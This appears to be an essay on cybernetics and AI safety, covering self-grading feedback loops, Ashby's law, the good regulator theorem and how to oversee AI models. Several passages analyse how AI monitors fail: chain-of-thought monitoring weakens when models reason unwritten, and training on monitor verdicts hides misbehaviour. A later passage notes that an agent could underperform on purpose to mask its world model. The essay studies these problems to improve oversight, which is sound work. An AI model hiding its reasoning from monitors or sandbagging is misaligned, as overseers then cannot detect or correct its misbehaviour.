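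Suppose 200-word answers serve people best, but a model writes 400-word answers, and each round of training moves their length halfway toward the length its graders score highest. If the only grader is the latest copy of the model, and it gives the highest scores to answers of its own length, the answers will stay at 400 words. They would also stay at 300 or 4,000 words if they started there, because every length is a fixed point. The grader and the model will agree perfectly in each case, so we can't use their agreement to learn what people need.

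If people grade a tenth of the answers, the average preferred length is 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 400 = 380 words, so the model moves to 390, then to 380.5 in the next round. The excess over 200 words halves about every 14 rounds. A small amount of human grading can therefore correct the loop, provided the graders know what a good answer is and nothing else counteracts their grades. If the model slightly prefers longer answers each time it judges, grading a tenth may not be enough.

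Self-preference does less harm when a judge compares work written in the same style. A judge that adds five points to everything in its own style may wrongly rank a model's report above a person's, but it will still rank two reports in that style correctly because both get the extra points. Developers can also avoid the problem when a computer can check the answer, as with a formal proof. Most of Epoch's tasks, such as planning research and designing graphics, could not be checked this way because someone has to decide what counts as good.

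Research on AI safety depends on AI judges too. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions in Tice's experiment, and Tice's team used GPT-5.2 to validate them. One of OpenAI's tests in the follow-up study used a reasoning model to look for deception in another model's chain of thought. All the versions faced the same questions and judges, so this doesn't invalidate either study. But a blind spot shared by the judge and the tested models would not show up as a difference between versions.

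### Monitors and training

Developers use monitors to catch misbehaviour while a model is working. According to UK AISI, one leading AI agent typically reviews another's actions and written reasoning. This monitoring is becoming less reliable as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

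Lindsey's team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models. It used to aim for a complete account of their mechanisms, but in December 2026 it announced that it was concentrating on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Some of its tools translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic now runs monitors based on these tools while people use its models. The team does not consider the monitors reliable enough to be the main defence.

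A monitor's findings can influence how a developer trains the next model, and training on the monitor's verdicts can make them less informative. A fall in warnings could therefore mean that the model misbehaves less or that the monitor misses more. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of misbehaviour and flags 90 of 10,000 runs, so about 100 runs were bad. After retraining, it flags nine of 10,000. The model may now misbehave in only ten runs, or it may still misbehave in 100 and the monitor may catch only 9% of them.

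To resolve this, someone could examine a random 1,000 of the 10,000 runs with another method, since more runs with the same monitor won't help. Assuming the method catches most bad runs, they should find about one if the model has improved and about ten if it hasn't. The second method has to stay out of training, or it will eventually need checking as well. Statisticians follow the same rule when they test a prediction on data they didn't use to make it.

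Ashby's thermostat had a similar problem because it detected disturbances only through the errors they caused. A developer is better placed because it can pay for random checks when nothing appears to be wrong. It is hard to decide how long to keep paying for checks that find nothing.

### Loops through institutions

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of their institutions even if no AI system rebels. Companies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions will have less reason to look after them, and people will have less power to object. Even if a laboratory then withdrew its model, no one could restore the economy to its earlier state.

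For example, a government funded by taxes on wages loses money when its citizens are ill or badly educated, but one funded by taxes on data centres doesn't. Its citizens may then find it harder to get schools and hospitals, which makes them less productive and the government even less dependent on them. The loops can also reinforce one another across institutions. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying, which may produce laws that favour further automation.

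This argument is about incentives, and nobody has measured how strong each step is. Governments also respond to votes, courts and habit, and citizens might use the wealth that AI creates to protect their position. The paper's answer would be that people have to act while they still have influence. The paper is right that testing models one at a time would not detect the problem, because every model could do exactly what its owner asked.

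### Where requisite variety helps an overseer

Ashby's law of requisite variety, which describes how having few responses limits what a regulator can achieve, seems well suited to these problems and sometimes provides usable guidance.

Suppose an agent can cause 50 kinds of trouble and its overseer has five responses. If different kinds of trouble always lead to different outcomes under the same response, the overseer can't get the number of outcomes below ten. A sixth response lowers the minimum only to nine. Removing the agent's access to the systems behind 40 of the 50 kinds lowers it to two. Engineers already limit programs to the access those programs need, but the law shows why this can achieve more than training the overseer to respond in more ways.

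The regulator also has to detect the disturbance first. Under Ashby's law, the heater with three settings could hold 12 possible falls in temperature to four outcomes, provided its thermometer measured the exact fall. If the thermometer shows only "cold" or "very cold", the heater can use at most two settings and at least six outcomes remain. More settings wouldn't help. OpenAI had the same problem in April 2025. It could have delayed the update, changed the rewards or tried the model on volunteers first, but its main measurements looked equally good for a helpful update and a flattering one, so it needed better measurements.

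The popular version of the law, that an overseer must be as complex as the model, is false in general because the law's condition often fails. Switching a model off leads to much the same outcome however it was misbehaving, provided that the switch works and the overseer uses it in time, so one response can deal with thousands of disturbances. The difficulty is knowing when to use it. For a model with an astronomical number of possible conversations, nobody can list the disturbances or say which are equivalent, so saying that the overseer needs more variety only repeats that oversight is hard.

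Ashby's law is also limited because its table has fixed rows, whereas raters, judges and monitors change which kinds of misbehaviour the next model will show. An overseer who finds a good response to every row may face a different table after the next round of training. The law still holds for each table, but it doesn't describe how one table leads to the next.

### Whether control theory and causal models are enough

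Many engineers would say that they can handle this without second-order cybernetics. A causal diagram normally can't contain a circle, but putting dates on the steps turns the circle into a chain. This year's model affects this year's writing, which affects next year's model, which affects next year's writing. Researchers can then ask what would happen if they changed one link. Tice's team did this by training models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. The controlled experiment took a lot of computing time but didn't require a theory of observers.

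Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time, can handle the human side as well. Kanwal and Tran describe an interaction by the state of the world x, the person's preferences θ and beliefs b, the AI's action a, and m, the way in which designers have arranged the interaction. The next state depends on all five:

(x, θ, b) at time t + 1 ~ P( · | x, θ, b, a, m at time t).

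Kanwal and Tran propose that the AI should improve the person's estimated well-being, subject to limits on how it may change them. One limit requires the person's total inner conflict over the whole interaction to stay below a chosen tolerance. Such conflict arises, for example, when their immediate wants increasingly undermine their long-term commitments. Kanwal and Tran don't try to prevent all influence because they consider that impossible. They also criticise the rule that the AI should never do worse than it would by doing nothing, because that rule would often recommend doing nothing.

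Their constructivism comes partly from Piaget, who also influenced von Glasersfeld. Von Glasersfeld would have recognised their view that people form preferences through interaction and that even asking about a preference can change it. But they express this view in equations that other researchers can criticise in detail.

One of their limits, reflective endorsement, shows why that is useful. It requires that the person not strongly regret what happened, judging by the preferences they have at the end. The novelist who had come to love praise would pass this test easily, since by her changed wishes the ten weeks of praise were worth 90 points. A manipulator who changed a person's preferences enough would therefore satisfy the limit. Protecting the novelist would depend mostly on Kanwal and Tran's other limits, which are meant to prevent manipulation and false beliefs.

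The engineers' reply is largely right. Feedback control was also central to first-order cybernetics, but nothing in these models depends on what von Foerster added. He would have asked about m, which affects the person but isn't affected by anything in the equation. In practice, designers change m when they see how people respond, as OpenAI did when it added users' ratings to the rewards and again when it withdrew the update. Control theorists can include this by adding a rule for how m depends on the company's ratings and usage figures. The company would then be part of the system, and researchers could use the model to work out whether the company's reactions increased or reduced the flattery.

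## 2009–2026: attempts to bring cybernetics into AI safety

Since 2009, several people have tried to interest AI safety researchers in cybernetics. Most offered control theory or another part of first-order cybernetics, and few dealt with the observer.

### Controllers without models

In 2009 Richard Kennaway wrote two posts about control theory on LessWrong. Many readers there had learned from Yudkowsky's essays that an agent succeeds by forming accurate beliefs and predicting what its actions will do. Kennaway offered the thermostat as a counterexample. A thermostat can usually keep a room warm just by comparing one reading with one setting. It has no information about the sun or an open window, predicts nothing, and contains nothing that represents the room.

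Kennaway took his wider argument from William Powers, a control engineer who thought that people and animals act to keep their perceptions at the values they want. In one computer experiment, a person moves a mouse to keep a drifting mark lined up with a fixed one. The drifting mark's position is the mouse's position plus a random disturbance that the person can't see. When Kennaway tried it, the correlation between the mouse and the hidden disturbance was −0.987, where −1 is perfect opposition. In such tasks, the correlation between the mouse and the visible mark is close to zero. A psychologist looking for a link between what people saw and what they did would find almost none, even though people were responding to the mark the whole time.

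A controller can also keep its measurement on target without doing what its owner wants. Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on at 20 degrees and off at 21, and a candle beside it keeps it 5 degrees warmer than the room. The thermostat stays between 20 and 21, but the room cools to between 15 and 16. Kennaway gave a similar example from Britain's health service. A doctors' practice with a target of no appointments more than four weeks ahead can meet it by refusing to book further ahead, while patients wait as long as before.

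Readers mostly argued about the word "model". Some said that a thermostat has a model because its reading carries information about the room, or because its designer had a model. Kennaway replied that these readers normally used the word for something with the same structure as the thing it describes, and that a designer's model stays with the designer. He was right about the thermostat, but some readers pointed out that engineers build predictive models into controllers when simple feedback isn't good enough. For example, if a room loses 2 degrees an hour and the heater adds 4 degrees an hour for each degree of error, the room will settle half a degree too cold. A controller that measured the heat loss could cancel it directly.

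A later discussion on LessWrong came closer to AI safety by contrasting maximisers with "proportioners", whose effort is proportional to the error. Bostrom's paperclip counter would behave much better if it worked this way. Each recount divides the chance of a mistake by ten, so each would get a tenth of the effort of the one before, and all the later recounts together would take only a ninth of the effort of the first. But a proportioner far from its goal might still do a lot of damage, and its designers would have to make sure it remained a proportioner.

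Powers's larger theory had less success. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander reviewed Powers's book in *Book Review* (2017) on his blog, Slate Star Codex, which many AI safety researchers read. He found Powers most convincing on low-level functions such as muscle tension.

### Heylighen's brain in a vat

The philosopher David Chalmers argued that people should take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, and a journal collected 26 responses. One came from the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, who had claimed in a co-written work that there is no objective way to determine whose view is right. In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), he argued that intelligence depends on a constant, detailed exchange with the world through the senses and movement, so it could not arise in a closed system. He expected superhuman intelligence to come only from a self-organising network of people,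 computers and other technologies, which he called the Global Brain.

Bostrom and Carl Shulman, a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, wrote a paper for the same collection, so this objection appeared alongside work on AI safety. In *The Singularity*, his reply to all the responses, Chalmers listed Heylighen among four sceptics who had expressed doubts "without really engaging these arguments". Chalmers wrote that if intelligence needs a body and a culture, engineers can give an AI a robot body and put it among other intelligent systems, or simulate its surroundings. Heylighen had also suggested that a lack of values might slow the intelligence explosion until it levelled off. Chalmers answered that this would not affect an AI with a rich environment, since Heylighen's only reason for expecting AI to lack values was that values require such an environment.

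Chalmers's reply rebuts the claim that superhuman AI is impossible. Heylighen's premise has since weakened too, because language models acquired most of their abilities from text, without a body. His picture of a network has held up better, since these models learned from the writing of millions of people and now act through the internet. But it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular model is safe.

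### Hard choices and missing disciplines

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) cited von Foerster and Pask. Gilbert worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an alignment research centre at UC Berkeley, so at least one person in the field had encountered some second-order cybernetics.

They criticized the assumption that people's values already exist in a definite form, so that an AI only has to learn them. They distinguished uncertainty, where there is an answer that the AI doesn't know, from indeterminacy, where people have not yet settled on one. Suppose a town allows delivery robots on its pavements. A survey can find out whether residents want deliveries before seven in the morning. But if nobody has ever had to make a rule for a robot that meets a wheelchair on a narrow pavement, there is no rule for a survey to find. The residents have to work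 one out, and the robots' presence may change what they think.

Dobbe and colleagues therefore wanted developers to give the people affected by a system ways to object to its design as well as its performance. Residents can't use a form that asks them to rate each delivery from one to five to say that there should be no robots on the pavement. Dobbe and colleagues treated such dissent as feedback of a kind the system had not received before.

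They concluded that AI safety "is rediscovering cybernetics on new ground", which suggests that the field had not learned these ideas from cybernetics. They cited von Foerster together with Wiener for the general point that feedback relates actions to goals. Their argument does not depend on the references to cybernetics, because its more specific parts came from elsewhere. They took the idea that safety belongs to a whole system, and not to any one component, from systems engineering. They also used the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of a hard choice, in which neither option is better and yet they are not equally good. Such choices violate the completeness axiom of expected utility theory.

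AI safety researchers have since studied changing values, but they have usually kept the assumption that Dobbe and colleagues attacked. In the 2024 paper on changing reward functions, for instance, an AI can alter what a person wants, but the model still assumes that the person wants something definite at every moment.

Roman Leventov made a much broader appeal in *A multi-disciplinary view on AI safety research*. He wished LessWrong were more like the Santa Fe Institute, where experts in different subjects work on the same problems, and he listed dozens of disciplines that could help. He estimated that fewer than ten people active in AI safety deeply understood most of them. His list included control theory and theories of observation, and he described his own view of knowledge as constructivist, but he did not list cybernetics, which had combined these subjects.

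### Beer's saying about purpose

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who applied cybernetics to organisations, used to say that the purpose of a system is what it does. In April 2025 Alexander attacked the saying on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. By that standard, he wrote, the purpose of a cancer hospital is to cure two-thirds of its patients, and the purpose of New York's buses is to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. But the hospital is trying to cure everyone and often fails, and the emissions are a side effect. He searched for the saying on X and found that most people just praised it as a great insight. Those who gave an example almost always used it to accuse an institution of intending its worst results.

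Many readers defended the saying, and Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*. The most popular defence was that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, it may have another purpose. Alexander agreed that this was worth considering but thought the saying made it sound like the only possible explanation. Another reader said that Beer meant people to treat a system as a black box and ignore what its managers claimed. Alexander accepted this as a rule for specialists, but not for ordinary life, where we can learn a good deal from stated aims and from who lobbied for a policy. He also argued that knowing a system's purpose helps predict what it will do. Someone who assumes that Iran's intelligence service is trying to keep Israeli spies out will expect it to question security staff, even if it usually fails to catch anyone.

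The dispute was about institutions, but it matters for AI because people also have to infer a model's goals from its behaviour. Neither side used the older cybernetic definition, in which a system has a purpose if the remaining distance from a goal controls its behaviour. That definition would have settled many of the examples. To apply it, we disturb the system and see what it corrects. A bus company replaces ten buses that break down, but if ten electric buses reduce its emissions, it doesn't order diesel buses to raise them again. It therefore controls transport and not emissions. A hospital that tries a second drug when the first fails is trying to cure patients, even if many die. But Beer's defenders have a reasonable argument if a government office gets faster software and then adds enough new forms to make it as slow as before.

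The same test works on an AI agent. When Anthropic's investigators told Mythos 5 in replays that its target was on the public internet, it sometimes looked for a simulated target instead. This suggests that in those replays it was still pursuing the exercise and not simply trying to do harm. The investigators could not have learned this from the damage it had caused.

### The good regulator theorem

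Alignment researchers did take up one result from von Foerster's laboratory. Conant and Ashby (1970), both then at Illinois, presented a theorem that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with (have the same structure as) the system it regulates. They concluded that regulation requires making a model, and that a living brain must therefore learn by forming models of its environment. This seems to contradict Kennaway, whose thermostat had no model.

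The proof supports a weaker conclusion, that the best simple regulator always responds to the same state of the system in the same way. Conant and Ashby counted a regulator as successful if it made outcomes as predictable as possible. If a regulator varies between two responses to the same state, and these lead to different outcomes, it could make outcomes more predictable by always giving the response that leads to whichever outcome is already more common. If both responses lead to the same outcome, switching between them is a needless complication.

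In Conant and Ashby's theorem, a regulator is a "model" of a system as long as it always responds to the same state in the same way. Ashby's law allows a heater with three settings to deal with twelve possible falls in temperature. That heater is a model if it always uses the same setting for the same fall, even though nobody could work out the exact fall from the setting. A regulator that does the same thing in every state counts too, if that happens to be the best response. The theorem also assumes that the regulator can respond to the state itself, whereas a thermostat responds only to the error that remains. Kennaway's example therefore doesn't contradict the theorem.

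John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, repaired the good regulator theorem on LessWrong in 2021. He changed the setup so that the regulator receives only partial evidence about the state and has to store information from that evidence before it receives one of several possible tasks.

For example, a market trader looks at the sky in the morning and later decides whether to cover her stall. If covering it always costs £5 and rain would always ruin £10 of goods, she should cover it when the chance of rain is above 50%. She only needs to remember whether the chance was above 50%, so she can remember a 35% chance and a 40% chance the same way. But if the costs vary from day to day, she may need to tell them apart. On a day when covering costs £3 and rain would ruin £8 of goods, she should leave the stall open at 35%, when the expected loss from rain is £2.80, and cover it at 40%, when the expected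 loss is £3.20. If the costs could be any amounts, she has to remember the chance itself.

Wentworth's theorem generalises this. An ideal regulator has to store the probabilities if, for any two different sets of them, some possible task would call for different actions. Stored probabilities are much closer to what Kennaway and his readers normally meant by a model. The theorem also explains why a thermostat, which has only one task, doesn't need a model.

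Researchers at Google DeepMind have since proved related results about agents that are good but not perfect. In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt showed that an agent that performs well across enough changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. In 2025, Richens and colleagues showed that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, and that researchers can recover this model from the agent's choices.

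Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 70% of the time, and the robot must choose between pairs of goals for its next ten pushes. If the options are for the door to open at most six times or more than six times, it should choose more than six, which has a 65% chance. If they are at most seven or more than seven, it should choose at most seven, which has a 62% chance. These choices show that the robot expects about seven successes in ten, and using more pushes would give a more precise estimate.

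This could help an overseer find out what an agent expects its actions to do without examining its internals. But the 2025 proof assumes that the agent can see the full state of its environment and pursues the goals it is given. An agent that underperformed on purpose could make its model look worse than it is. The theorem also doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results, which may not need a model of their environment.

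None of this work needs second-order cybernetics, though the 2025 result, like Moore's theorems, concerns what an observer can learn by testing a machine. Conant and Ashby's claim was precise enough for someone to find, and then close, the gap between the theorem and its popular interpretation.

### Second-order proposals for AI

The newer proposals can fairly be judged by whether they provide a new method, prediction or result. In *Exploring the Human-AI Nexus*, Koering (2023) worries that algorithms could turn people into trivial machines. The paper cites Yudkowsky on friendly AI, so at least one second-order cyberneticist had looked at AI safety. But Koering describes the paper as a personal position, and its main proposal is that people should reflect on the ethics of how they develop and use AI as well as on its results.

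The paper also leaves out predictability, the most useful part of von Foerster's idea. Von Foerster's trivial machines are predictable, whereas Koering defines a trivial machine as one that lacks any capacity for self-reflection. A loss of self-reflection is hard to measure. A researcher using von Foerster's definition could give a recommendation system to some people and not others, then check whose choices became easier to predict. The results would need careful interpretation, because people can also become more predictable by learning what they like.

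Wu and Or's *Towards Open Complex Human—AI Agents Collaboration System for Problem-Solving and Knowledge Management* (2025) presents a design for teams of people and AI agents, and relates two feedback loops in the design to second-order cybernetics. It also proposes using Pask's conversation theory to help people and AI systems build knowledge together. Wu and Or survey much existing work and offer what they call a conceptual architecture. It would pass the test only if someone showed that a team using it catches more mistakes than a team with ordinary supervision.

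The strongest candidate is *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026), a doctoral thesis on evaluating generative AI. Rebecca Johnson calls her approach enactivist. Enactivism, which Varela helped to found, holds that meaning arises through interaction. She argues that a benchmark partly creates what it seems to record. Unlike Koering, she also built a benchmark, the World Values Benchmark, mostly during an internship at Google.

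The benchmark compares a model's answers with World Values Survey responses from different countries. A tester puts each question in several wordings, measures the probability the model gives each answer, averages the results, corrects for a bias toward particular answers, and compares the resulting distribution with each country's. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 60%, while 70% of people in one country and 95% in another said yes. The model's most probable answer matches the majority in both countries, but a standard measure of the difference between distributions gives 0.03 bits for the first and 0.48 for the second. On a question about having homosexuals as neighbours, the tested model's answers were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those from the Netherlands.

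Johnson therefore passes at least part of the test, because she offers a method and results. The method is less new than readers might expect from the philosophy. In 2023 Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic had already compared a model's probabilities for survey answers with those of people in many countries, partly using the same survey. Johnson usefully adds several wordings and a correction for bias, but survey researchers have long known that wording affects answers. Her enactivism may well have led her to look for these effects, though someone who rejected it could still use the benchmark and get the same numbers.

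Her larger claim, that we amplify what we measure, could yield a new prediction. If a benchmark changes the models it measures, models trained after developers adopt it should change more on the qualities it scores than on similar qualities it leaves out. A researcher could test this by keeping some questions secret.

### Neglect in particular or in general

AI safety researchers may have ignored second-order cybernetics because they ignored most outside fields. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, have the largest dataset on the field's isolation. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. AI ethics is the neighbouring field that studies present harms such as unfair decisions. They found that 83% of collaborations stayed within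 one field, and that 5% of the papers provided more than 85% of the connections between the two fields.

The separation is less complete than these figures make it seem. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% used keywords from both fields. The study left out preprints and forum posts, where much AI safety research first appears, so it may miss both some of the most isolated researchers and some who read widely.

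Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship rather than citations because a shared paper is clearer evidence of collaboration. But co-authorship data can't show whether AI safety researchers read von Foerster, who died in 2002 and could not have written a paper with any of them. The study does show that safety researchers often worked apart from people at the same conferences who were studying the same systems. If they seldom collaborated with those people, we don't need to assume they particularly disliked cybernetics to explain why they didn't seek out a small society with its own journals.

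Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* also reports complaints from language researchers that newcomers to one branch of AI safety "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. (Transformer's main funder also funds a good deal of AI safety research.) The field's isolation was only partly its own choice. David Krueger, who led the study of hidden incentives in learning systems, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe".

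AI safety borrowed from economics, logic, philosophy and psychology, so general isolation can't be the whole explanation. It even took Conant and Ashby's theorem from the Illinois laboratory, but not von Foerster's theory of the observer. To find out whether researchers avoided second-order cybernetics in particular, somebody would have to compare how often safety papers cite it with how often they cite another outside subject of similar size and age that also offers few theorems or procedures. If both counts were close to zero, the lack of usable results would be a better explanation than prejudice against cybernetics.
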